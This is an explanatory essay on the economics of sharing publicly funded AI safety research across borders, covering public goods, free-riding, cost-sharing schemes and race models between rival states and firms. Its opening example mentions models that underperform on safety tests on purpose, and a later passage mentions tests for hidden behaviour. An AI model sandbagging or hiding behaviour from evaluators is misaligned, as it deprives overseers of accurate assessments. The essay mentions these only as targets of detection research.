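# Sharing Publicly Funded AI Safety Research Across Borders

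## What AI safety research produces and why knowledge is a public good

AI safety research is research on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI systems. It includes methods for training models to behave as intended, tests that look for dangerous abilities, and the software that runs those tests. The companies that build AI do much of this research. Governments now pay for some of it too, through grants and through AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

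Suppose one of these governments pays a team that finds a way to tell when a model is performing worse on a safety test than it could, and the government must decide whether to publish the method. If it publishes, companies in other countries can use the method immediately for free, and so can foreign states, including hostile ones. If it keeps the method secret, developers elsewhere will go on releasing models without the check, and the harm from an unsafe model may cross the border.

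Since the 1950s, economists have had a vocabulary for describing what kind of good a safety method is. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), written by sixteen researchers from Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, applies that vocabulary to AI. It draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine how well the idea of a public good fits AI safety.

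### Rivalry and exclusion

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a grain of rice as an example of a rival good and a symphony as an example of a non-rival one. The economist Paul Samuelson made this property central to the modern theory of public goods in 1954, when he described goods whose consumption by one person "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". A few years later Richard Musgrave added a second test, whether anyone can keep people from using the good. A landowner can fence the land and call the police, but someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it.

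Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good. The examples here come from AI.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an hour of computing time on a cluster of AI chips | Common good: the open web as a source of training data |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: test results that a few governments pass among themselves | Public good: a published method for testing a model |

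The web fits the definition of a public good least well. Reading a page does not use it up, but *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) argues that AI companies can still deplete the web, because cheap machine-written text lowers its quality and because people who get answers from a chatbot stop visiting the sites where other people write.

Few real goods fit entirely in one cell. In a 1955 passage reproduced in Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods*, Samuelson called his public good a "strong polar case" and expected most government activity to be a blend. A good can also move from one cell to another. Radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology later let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid.

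### What the research produces and what it uses

Most of what a safety team produces is information. A paper on a testing method is non-rival because one person's reading it doesn't reduce its value to other readers. Software is nearly non-rival. Copying it costs almost nothing, but someone has to maintain the original, and time an engineer spends fixing one user's bug is unavailable for fixing another's. Test results on named models are also non-rival, but a tester may hold them under terms the developer set in return for access.

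Anyone can copy a record of how a model behaved without using it up. But publishing a set of test questions can make it much less useful. If the questions end up in the text that developers use to train later models, a high score may reflect memorized answers.

Blomquist and colleagues, however, class the inputs to research, such as computing power, funding and specialised talent, as both rival and excludable. Time that a chip or a researcher spends on one project is unavailable for another. Access to a model is partly similar, since the developer can refuse it and every query takes computing time. But the trained model itself is a file that the developer could copy for everyone at trivial cost, though it often chooses not to. So a government that shares its safety research is mostly sharing the outputs, and the recipient still needs its own people and machines to do much with them (economists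 call this absorptive capacity).

Knowledge is non-rival by nature, but people can still be excluded from it. A method that an AI safety institute keeps in a locked folder is a club good, available only to those with access. It becomes a public good when the institute posts it, and the institute cannot take it back afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Boudewijn Bouckaert's suggestion that some goods are public because governments provide them, whereas the usual account is that governments provide them because they are public. His suggestion may be wrong as a general theory, but it seems about right for publicly funded safety research.

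Research can be kept secret only for so long. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that any productive use of information reveals some of it, and that staff take it with them when they change employers. Blomquist and colleagues similarly write that interpretability techniques (methods for working out what happens inside a model) may stay restricted for a time but end up influencing practice across the field. They also note that open preprints and open-source code have been the norm in that field. That norm depends on many people choosing to publish, so it could change.

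### Why markets pay too little for research

With an ordinary good, each buyer weighs the price against his or her own benefit, and that is enough. A non-rival good serves everybody at once, so the right comparison adds up all the benefits. In the textbook version that Krugman, Wells and Graddy give, the efficient quantity is the one at which

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC,

where each MB is one user's benefit from a little more of the good and MC is what that little more costs. No single user gets the whole sum, so no single user will pay for the efficient amount.

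The *Stanford Encyclopedia* works through a small case that transfers easily to two countries. Each values a safety method at 100, and the method costs 150 to develop. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If one pays alone, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Now look at it from one country's side. If the other is going to pay, staying out is worth 100 and joining is worth 25. If the other is not going to pay, staying out costs nothing and paying alone costs 50. Staying out wins either way, so nobody develops a method that the two of them together value at 200. This is free-riding, and it has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. (The two countries here are identical. Real ones are not, and that changes the result a good deal.)

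Arrow's paper explains why markets underinvest in research. Research is risky, and insuring researchers against failure weakens their incentive to succeed. Information is also hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its value until they see it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Any customer can also copy it and become a competitor. Patents help somewhat, but Arrow thought they could never cover everything a discovery makes possible, such as prompting another inventor to investigate the same area.

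More fundamentally, fixing the incentive to produce knowledge reduces its use. In a hypothetical example based on Arrow's model, developers run safety tests that cost 60 each. At a price of *p* they will buy 100 − *p* tests, so they run 40. Someone then invents a tool that cuts the cost of each test to 10.

If the inventor owns the tool and can charge for every use, the most profitable price is 55. Developers run 45 tests and the inventor collects 2,025. If the tool is free, the price falls to 10 and developers run 90 tests. Half of the useful tests therefore go undone under ownership, even though the tool already exists and costs nothing to share. But an inventor who expects to earn nothing from free release has no commercial reason to develop the tool.

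Giving an inventor ownership of the tool does not even ensure that it gets built. If the tool were free to use, developers would gain 3,250 more from it than they did from the old tests. Research costing 2,500 would therefore be well worth doing, but a private inventor who can collect at most 2,025 will not do it.

Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, has to finance research. In principle, the results should then be available to everyone for no more than the cost of passing them on. He expected the shortfall in funding to be worst for basic research, which is used only as an input to more research. Companies' incentives to fund safety work probably vary in the same way. A company has much stronger reasons to pay for a filter that stops its chatbot from embarrassing it than for a general method that mainly lowers the risk that other companies'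 models pose to strangers.

Richard Nelson had made much the same case in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he stood by most of it but corrected his assumption that nobody could patent the findings of basic science. Courts had allowed many such patents, for example on purified proteins and isolated genes, and some patent holders used them to keep competing researchers out. Nelson thought this was bad for progress because technologies advance through many rival attempts, nobody can tell beforehand which will work, and an owner who controls the underlying science can decide who may try. His argument applies fairly well to AI safety, because researchers do not agree on which methods will keep working for more capable models.

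He had become less satisfied with "market failure" as an explanation of why universities and public laboratories do research. Showing that markets do something badly does little to explain what other institutions do well. In 1959, for example, he had credited universities and public laboratories with habitually making their findings fully public. The theory also has a more practical weakness: it implies that research needs more funding but does not show how much. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, complained that economists define underinvestment poorly and seldom measure it.

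Research spillovers (benefits that reach parties who did not pay) also cross borders. A government that funds research recovers part of them by taxing the firms and people who gain, but it cannot tax those abroad. The online essay *R&D is a Huge Externality, So Why Do Markets Do So Much of it?* makes this point and adds that a large economy at the technological frontier, such as the United States, still keeps a big share of the value. A small country with no frontier developer (a company that trains AI models among the most capable of their time) would keep much less of the commercial value of safety research. It would benefit mostly from the lower risk, which it gets no matter who pays for the research.

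### Safety knowledge and a safe world

"AI safety is a public good" can refer to knowledge about safety or to a world without AI catastrophes. A safe world is strictly non-excludable, because nobody can limit the benefits of a low risk of global disaster to the countries that paid for it. Safety knowledge becomes non-excludable only after someone publishes it.

A 2016 post by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods to AI. It treated the technical problem of controlling a very capable AI as a "single best effort" good, like deflecting an asteroid, where one country's success is enough for all. It treated avoiding a race between states as a matter of "mutual restraint", like the non-use of nuclear weapons, and far harder to supply. The post assumed that governments would build the systems, which has not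 happened, but the distinction still holds because others have to apply a safety method even after one team has discovered it.

The argument that safety research should be published because safety is a public good also depends on the developers who matter reading the research and acting on it. Publishing a method does not improve safety if every frontier developer ignores it, and a method kept secret may still improve safety quite a lot if the leading developer uses it.

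### The claim that AI safety is a global public good

The phrase was in use before the Oxford-led paper. At a September 2024 meeting in Venice, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists called on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". Blomquist and colleagues compare that statement with others from the same year and find that they disagree about what the good is. The Venice scientists meant technical safety measures and verification. In the Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed, the good was scientific understanding. In a Chinese report released in Shanghai, it was the capacity to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body included nearly all of these, as well as infrastructure.

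The paper sorts the candidates into three layers. The technical layer consists of safe and reliable systems and the open-source tests and protocols that support them. Some of these also make AI more capable, so states that compete over capability will hesitate to share them. The knowledge layer consists of scientific understanding, which benefits from wider participation, although the expertise to apply it is concentrated in a few institutions and regions. The institutional layer consists of frameworks for governing AI and responding to incidents. Other countries can copy these freely, but the trained staff who make them work are scarce.

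The layers are useful, but the paper mixes description with prescription. It treats the public-good label as implying that safety knowledge should be universally accessible. Then, in a table of what makes each candidate non-excludable, it says of scientific understanding that knowledge "can be openly accessed", which is true only of knowledge that somebody has decided to make open.

The best warning from Blomquist and colleagues is that treating safety as a global public good could dilute the accountability of those with the most power to act. At present, people can tell the handful of companies and states that build the most advanced systems to make them safe. If safety is a global public good, it becomes everyone's job. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that companies may invest less if they have to share their advances while bearing the costs. Both worries are plausible but untested.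 The paper lists as an open question how far the public-goods framing has ever driven collective action.

Climate diplomacy suggests that calling AI safety research a public good need not make everyone equally responsible for AI safety. The UN climate convention treats a stable climate as a concern of all states but still gives them "common but differentiated responsibilities". An equivalent arrangement for AI safety would let everyone use the research but give frontier developers, and the states that host them, duties that nobody else has.

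## Free-riding when contributors differ in size and skill

In the two-country example, neither country would pay 150 for a safety method that each valued at 100. If one of them valued it at 200, it would pay the full 150 itself and still gain 50. Unequal countries can therefore get some research done without an agreement, but one country pays for it and too little gets done.

### One large contributor and two small ones

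Three hypothetical countries can all use the same published safety research. A is large and has several frontier developers, B is middle-sized and C is small. If together they spend G million dollars on research, each gains 2·b·√G million dollars, where b is how much the country values the results. A's b is 10, B's is 5 and C's is 2. Because of the square root, each extra million spent adds less than the one before. A country's net gain is its gain minus its own spending.

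When total spending is G million, one more million is worth b/√G million to a country. A country paying alone therefore stops when that value falls to 1 million, at G = b², so A would spend 100 million, B 25 million and C 4 million.

If all three decide at once, A spends 100 and the others spend nothing, because another million would then be worth only 0.5 million to B and 0.2 million to C. Since √100 is 10, A gains 200, or 100 after paying, while B gains 100 and C gains 40. B does as well as A even though it has half as much at stake.

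Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to provide it even if that member has to pay for all of it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may be a privileged group for some global public goods, and that a great power might contribute to AI safety simply by pursuing its own interests. They add that several great powers deciding separately may race one another, which would undo part of the benefit.

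A's 100 is well short of the best total. At that point, another million is worth 1 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.2 to C, for a total of 1.7, and costs 1. The three values of b sum to 17, so the joint gain is 2·17·√G, and the three together do best when √G = 17, or G = 289. They then gain 578, which leaves 289 after costs, compared with 240 after costs when A pays alone.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, derived both results for military alliances. In their version, a country called Big Atlantis buys all the defence it wants, and its ally Little Atlantis, which wants less, buys none. "Big" refers to how much a country values the good, so a small country that was unusually worried about AI could be the one that pays. They noted that real disparities should be less extreme, because help from an ally works partly like extra income, and the smaller country will usually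 spend some of it on the common good.

### Dividing the bill for a larger total

If A, B and C paid for 289 in proportion to benefit, with A paying 170, B 85 and C 34, B and C would be worse off than they are as free-riders, even though the split looks fair. Another division avoids making them worse off.

| Arrangement | Total research | A's net gain | B's net gain | C's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
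| A pays 100 alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| A pays 170, B 85, C 34 | 289 | 170 | 85 | 34 |
| A pays 191, B 70, C 28 | 289 | 149 | 100 | 40 |

With shares of 191, 70 and 28, A gains 49 and nobody loses. A could pay up to 240 without being worse off than when paying alone, so it could offer B and C something for signing. But an agreement that improves on free-riding has to charge A more than its share of the benefits, which A may find hard to explain to its taxpayers.

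Each country can also find a respectable principle to support the division it prefers. A would argue that countries should pay in proportion to their benefit, while B and C would argue that nobody should lose by joining. Zeckhauser writes that states do the same on climate change, each putting forward the principle for sharing out emission cuts that favours it. He blames these disputes for keeping the world far from an efficient agreement.

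Olson and Zeckhauser thought the small country usually has the advantage in such an argument, because the large country values the good more and so loses more if it carries out a threat to withhold it. The large country also has less to win, since even a generous contribution from a small ally adds little.

Their evidence came mostly from NATO. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across fourteen members, the rank correlation between the size of an economy and the percentage spent on defence was 0.49, which was statistically significant. With so few countries, though, removing one can change the correlation considerably. It falls to 0.36 without the United States, which would not be significant, and rises to 0.73 without Portugal.

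Portugal was small and poor but spent 7.7%. Zeckhauser later explained that the country still controlled colonies, so its army produced benefits that no ally shared. Private benefits like these make free-riding less severe, and Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that some distrust among allies may be useful because it makes each keep larger forces. Something similar could happen with AI safety, since a government that does not fully trust an ally's test results has a reason to pay for its own testers.

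Olson and Zeckhauser also thought that lecturing the small members about fairness was pointless, because these members contributed little out of self-interest and would contribute more only if their incentives changed.

### When one contribution replaces another

Suppose B gives 20 anyway. A still wants a total of 100, so it cuts its own spending to 80, which economists call crowding out. The three countries have as much research as before, but B's net gain falls from 100 to 80 and A's rises from 100 to 120, so B has in effect given A 20 million dollars.

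Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, analysed two contributors with gains of this general kind and found the same one-for-one replacement. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, used a broader model to show that moving a little wealth from one contributor to another leaves total contributions unchanged, because the first gives less and the second makes up the difference. A larger transfer can change who contributes, and then the total changes too.

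Bergstrom and his co-authors also studied how much government provision crowds out private contributions. If a government pays for a safety test that a frontier developer was about to build, it mostly saves the developer money.

Crowding out is complete only under fairly strict conditions. A must still be paying something (if B gave 120, A would drop to zero and the total would rise to 120). A must also regard B's research as a perfect substitute for its own. If B funds a line of work that A neglects, A has much less reason to cut its own funding. Barbieri and Malueg, who allow contributors to have private information, find that crowding out can be less than, equal to or greater than one-for-one. Crowding out may also disappear in an emergency. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew.

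Varian's main concern was what happens when contributors move in turn. If A can commit first to spending nothing, B will fund its own 25, and A will gain 2·10·√25 = 100, the same as its net gain from spending 100 itself. If b were 6 for B instead of 5, A would gain 120 by refusing to pay, and total research would fall from 100 to 36. So A is a less reliable funder when it has a fairly large ally. But such a refusal is hard to make credible. Once B had spent its 25, another million would be worth 2 million to A, and A would be tempted to start paying again.

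### The skill to use what others publish

So far we have assumed that every country has enough absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, to benefit fully from every published result. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed this idea for companies in two papers published in 1989 and 1990. They argued that a company's absorptive capacity depends largely on what it already knows.

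If C can use only a quarter of the benefit, its gain from A's research falls from 40 to 10. Raising total research from 100 to 289 would cost another 189 and bring C only 7 more. Raising the usable share from a quarter to a half would bring C 10 more with no new research. Helping C build skills may therefore be worth more to it than further papers.

Unlike a paper, training has to be paid for again in each country, so whether it is the better use of a budget depends on its price and on how many countries need it. Blomquist and colleagues want any global framework for AI safety to include capacity building and knowledge transfer, but they do not estimate the cost.

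Absorptive capacity also limits free-riding, because doing research is one of the main ways to acquire it. Cohen and Levinthal argued in 1989 that a company's own research produces both new results and the ability to learn from other people's results. If so, spillovers discourage research less than Arrow's argument implies, because a company that stops doing research also becomes worse at copying.

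Suppose B can use only half of what A publishes unless it has an active research programme of its own, which costs 20. If B free-rides, A produces 100 and B gets a benefit of 50. If B pays for the programme, A cuts back to 80 and the total stays at 100, but B can now use all of it and gets a net benefit of 80. B therefore contributes voluntarily, even though its contribution adds nothing to the total.

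Free-riding works better for B than for C. If a competent research team costs 35 in any country, C will not pay for one, because it would gain only 30. Small countries may therefore free-ride on safety research and still get little out of it.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

In the example, a million dollars adds the same amount to research no matter who spends it. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone benefits. He imagined an island whose inhabitants each build the sea wall along their own piece of coast, where everyone's safety depends on the lowest section because the sea comes in there. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

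If safety research were purely best-shot, A would still have to spend 100 on its own attempt, and B's smaller attempt of 20 would add nothing.

The roles are reversed for a weakest-link good, where the level everyone enjoys is the lowest that any country reaches. Suppose safety works this way and each country must run its own checks. C will spend 4, and A and B gain nothing by spending more, although the three together would do best at about 32 each. Hirshleifer argued that free-riding does less damage to weakest-link goods, and there would be no shortfall if the three countries were identical, but when they are unequal, the poorest or least interested one limits the level of safety for all.

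A then has a selfish reason to help C. If A pays 21 to raise C to 25, the level B would choose for itself, A's net gain rises from 36 to 54, B's from 16 to 25, and C's from 4 to 16.

AI safety includes all three kinds of task. Blomquist and colleagues classify a breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has some property) as a best shot, jointly developing testing standards as an aggregate effort, and basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every country as a weakest link.

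| How contributions combine | AI safety tasks | What free release does |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Looking for failures in models, repeating experiments, collecting incident reports | Lets contributors build on one another's work instead of repeating it |
| Best shot | Discovering a new training method or a proof technique | Makes one team's success available to everyone |
| Weakest link | Checking each model before release, protecting model files from theft | Makes the tools cheaper but does not supply the staff or the will to use them |

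These categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. Several attempts at a best-shot problem can all be worth funding, because nobody knows beforehand which team will make a discovery. The same research may also move from one category to another. For example, finding a reliable test for hidden behaviour in models is a best-shot problem, but getting every frontier developer to run it is a weakest-link problem.

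That second step is usually harder. In Barrett's classification, as AI Impacts reproduces it, enforcing an agreement is usually difficult for a weakest-link good, which needs universal minimum standards, but not normally for a best-shot good.

### Companies as contributors

The arithmetic is much the same if A, B and C are companies. The leading developer may fund safety research that its smaller competitors use for free, but it will stop adding money when another million would bring it less than a million in benefit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, noted that companies that enter a market late can free-ride on the leader's research, and that this sometimes outweighs the advantage of being first. They added that when companies are in a race, safety work also takes time that a competitor may use to get ahead.

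They thought cooperation was more likely when developers trust each other and when a company has little to lose if its competitors do not reciprocate. A company probably loses less by publishing a test method than by delaying a product, because it can still use the method.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that companies spend too little on AI safety research because much of the benefit goes to others and most of the cost is fixed and comes at the start. The fixed cost discourages spending even when nobody can copy the research. Suppose a method costs 60 to develop and is worth 1 for every million users it protects. A single company with 100 million users would gain 100 and develop it. If those users were split evenly among four companies, each would gain only 25, so none would develop it.

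Trout expects companies to do too little exploratory safety research, such as attempts to build systems with provable safety guarantees, because it costs a lot before it produces anything and competitors can use much of what it produces. He does not claim that companies neglect all safety work. They have put a lot of effort into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

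The theory is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority. The survey does not measure how much research is missing or show that spillovers are the cause. He also mentions an opposite effect, in which companies may compete on safety and even overspend on it when customers can see how safe a product is and easily switch to a similar one. That effect should be stronger for a chatbot's everyday reliability than for protection against a rare catastrophe.

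### What the remedies require

Matching funds make each extra dollar of research cheaper for the party that spends it. Suppose A pays for the first 100 alone, and for every dollar of research above that B pays 29 cents, C pays 12 and A pays the remaining 59. A will now keep funding research until the total reaches 289, where the last dollar is worth 59 cents to it. The net gains are about 129 for A, 114 for B and 46 for C, so all three do better than when A pays alone. In a related result, Varian proved that if two contributors each choose a rate at which to subsidise the other, they settle on the rates that produce the efficient total.

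The starting point of 100 matters because if B and C match from the first dollar, they pay 85 and 34, and both would rather have free-ridden. A also has a reason to claim that it would have spent only 60 without the match, and nobody can check that claim. So a matching scheme needs donors who will keep their promise and a believable estimate of what the recipient would have spent anyway.

With assessed dues, each member pays a fixed percentage of a common budget. Olson and Zeckhauser credit Thomas Schelling with a proposal to fix the percentages but not the total. If each country's percentage matches its share of the benefits, all three countries in the example want the same budget, 289. If each pays a third, A wants 900, B wants 225 and C wants 36.

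NATO members paid for shared pipelines and supply depots in roughly this way, each covering a negotiated percentage. On Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63% of the members' combined income and accounted for about 74% of their military spending, but paid only 37% of the bill for shared facilities. This supports their theory that sharing the cost of each addition changes who pays. The test is imperfect, though, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries.

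Members also have to pay their dues. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1961 larger members of the United Nations generally met more of their assessments than smaller ones, even though a member that failed to pay could lose prestige and membership rights. A research fund would need an accepted formula, an agreed budget and some penalty for arrears. It would also need to give B and C a reason to sign, since dues in proportion to benefit leave them worse off than free-riding.

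A minimum-participation rule can supply that reason. Suppose A, B and C agree to pay 204, 60 and 25, but only if all three sign. Their net gains would be 136, 110 and 43. If C refuses, the agreement fails, A goes back to paying 100 alone and C gains 40 instead of 43, so C should sign.

The weakness of this rule is that A and B would still gain by cooperating without C. Their best total is 225, which would give C 60 without contributing. If C expects them to go ahead, it will stay out. The rule therefore works only if the willing members would abandon the research when one country refuses, and governments that think the research prevents disasters are unlikely to do that.

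A membership club reduces what a country gets if it refuses to pay. If A keeps its results from non-members, B can no longer get 100 for free. Outside the club, B would have to fund its own 25 million of research and would be left with only 25 after paying. Proportional dues would leave it with 85, which makes joining more attractive.

The club must control something outsiders want, and its threat to exclude them must be believable. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted such threats in military alliances, since abandoning an ally strengthens the common enemy. The same doubt applies to safety research when an outsider's unsafe model could harm the members. Exclusion is also wasteful because, with total research at 289, C would lose research worth 68 to it and the members would save nothing.

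American nuclear operators tied safety work to insurance. According to Trout, an operator that wants cover from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and conducts research. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes a law requiring frontier developers to carry catastrophe insurance, ideally from a mutual they own together. Their premiums would help pay for shared safety research. He concedes that such an insurer would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its members' existing products, so governments would still have to pay for that work.

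A club of this kind can publish its findings and still charge for membership, because it can limit the insurance to members. Governments could similarly release the papers to everyone but reserve other benefits for those who pay, such as votes on what to fund next or help from the staff who wrote the tools.

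## Sharing safety research with a rival

A, B and C could free-ride on one another, but none of them lost anything when another gained. If A and B are rivals, A can lose when B gains. Suppose A publishes a method that makes AI systems less likely to malfunction. B's systems become safer, and the expected harm to A from accidents in B falls by $30 million. But B also starts selling those systems abroad sooner, and A's companies lose $40 million. A ends up $10 million worse off by publishing, although both countries are safer.

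Most of the 40 million goes to B, so someone who cared equally about both countries would still want A to publish, but A's government answers to its own taxpayers. If the two countries are military rivals, A's loss can be larger, because A may count any increase in B's strength as harm to itself.

### Riskier behaviour after safer technology

Sharing the method may also make B more likely to deploy a risky system, an effect economists call risk compensation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that B deploys the system, and a 10% chance that deployment causes an accident that harms both countries. The total risk is 3%. A then shares a method that cuts the risk from deployment to 4%. If B's plans stay the same, the total risk falls to 1.2%. But B now has less reason to hold back. If its chance of deploying rises to 75%, the total risk is back at 3%, and if it rises any further, A has made an accident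 more likely by sharing.

How much more likely B becomes to deploy depends on how it decides. Suppose B would lose 100 in an accident, and so deploys whenever deployment is worth more than 10 to it. With the safer method, it deploys whenever deployment is worth more than 4. If the value of deployment is uniformly distributed between 0 and about 14.3, B deploys with probability 0.3 before A shares and 0.72 afterwards. The total risk is then 2.88%, hardly lower than before.

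Sharing a weaker method that cut the accident risk only to 7% would raise the total to about 3.6%, because B would deploy with probability 0.51. On these assumptions, sharing a method reduces the total only if it brings the accident risk below about 4.3%. But if B would deploy regardless, any improvement would help.

### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies risk compensation in a model of two states racing to deploy a powerful technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

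Stafford and colleagues set the harm to each state from a disaster at 1 and the harm from losing the race at *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that they call enmity. Even bitter enemies would therefore rather lose the race than suffer a shared disaster, but they often risk one anyway because it might not happen.

Now suppose safety research makes the most capable version less dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity (*e* = 0.3), both states always deploy that version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can wait. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the whole race more dangerous. These figures describe the safest outcome consistent with each state's self-interest, so real states could do worse.

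When enmity is higher, states deploy their most capable versions even when the risk is considerable, so a safety method reduces their caution less. Sharing is thus more likely to reduce accidents between bitter enemies than between mild rivals. But bitter enemies also lose the most from each other's success, so governments may be least willing to share when sharing would do the most for safety.

Sharing could instead raise the laggard's general level of knowledge and close the gap. Whether this makes the race safer depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's inferior technology works. If enmity is high and the inferior technology works well, the laggard will gamble on technology it barely understands, and the leader may also take more risk to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Helping the laggard catch up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance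 more safely. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, it will wait, and helping it catch up gives both states a reason to deploy.

Some races carry no risk. In another example, a state at level 2 that deploys the weaker version runs a 1% risk of disaster. If a laggard's attempt has a one-in-eight chance of ending the race, nobody deploys before mastering the technology as long as enmity is at most 0.16. Just above that level, a tie is more dangerous than a gap. A gap becomes more dangerous than a tie only when enmity and the laggard's chances are both high enough.

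Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it reduces the risk substantially, or should work on making a less powerful version safer. They are writing about weapons and do not claim that sharing is usually harmful. Their advice would be hard to follow in a field that advances through many small papers, because there may be no single paper that makes a system safe enough.

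### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) takes this idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In their model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that hurts both states. At some point neither can predict, a discovery will produce an AI so powerful that its owner gains permanently at the other's expense.

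Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader is certain to reach the powerful AI first, while the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard uses only what the leader has already tried.

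Each side must prefer the deal to a race, and that depends on the size of the gap between them. In one numerical example, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary AI discoveries are fairly valuable and the final prize is large. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without any deal.

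Lower stakes can make the bargain impossible. When Stafford and Trager reduced the cost of losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader would not share, whatever the size of the gap, because it had less to fear from a race.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing works. A laggard that takes the money falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will not agree to stop racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also found cases in which the deal survives even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and others in which it survives even if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries.

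The bargain depends on the leader having knowledge it can withhold. If it has already published everything, the laggard gains nothing by promising restraint. The model therefore supports restricted sharing but not free release. It also does not include spending on safety. The leader shares technical knowledge in general, which may include ways of operating a system safely.

The nuclear precedent is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies that found states were more likely to pursue weapons after receiving civilian nuclear help, but one of those studies also found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

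### What a rival learns about capability

Some safety research reveals how capable the sharing country's systems are. For instance, a report on how a named model performed in a test of hacking ability gives a rival a fairly good idea of how far ahead or behind its own systems are.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states in their model compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the result looks settled, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. Overall, the race was less risky with open information than with private information, except when a small lead greatly raised the chance of winning.

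A government can avoid part of this problem by publishing a test without the scores of its own country's models. The rival can then use the test but learns much less about how those models perform.

### Racing and pacing

Two models from 2026 involve companies that choose how fast to develop AI. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can each advance at any speed from a full pause to a maximum. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race, always going at full speed, or pace themselves. When both are at the threshold, pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

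If the risk above the threshold is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone), but pacing, or lasting joint restraint, is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is.

Safety research therefore favours pacing when it makes the threshold rise faster, because firms that keep to the threshold can then grow faster. But it favours racing when it makes being above the threshold less dangerous.

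There is a simple condition for when two level firms at the threshold would both do at least as well by pacing forever as by racing forever:

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here λ is the disaster risk per year from racing, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, and α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 5% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, pacing is better for both once the risk reaches 2.5% a year. If safety advances at four-fifths of full speed, 1% a year is enough. Each firm may still be tempted to pull ahead, so this condition does not guarantee that they will pace themselves. The temptation is greater when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

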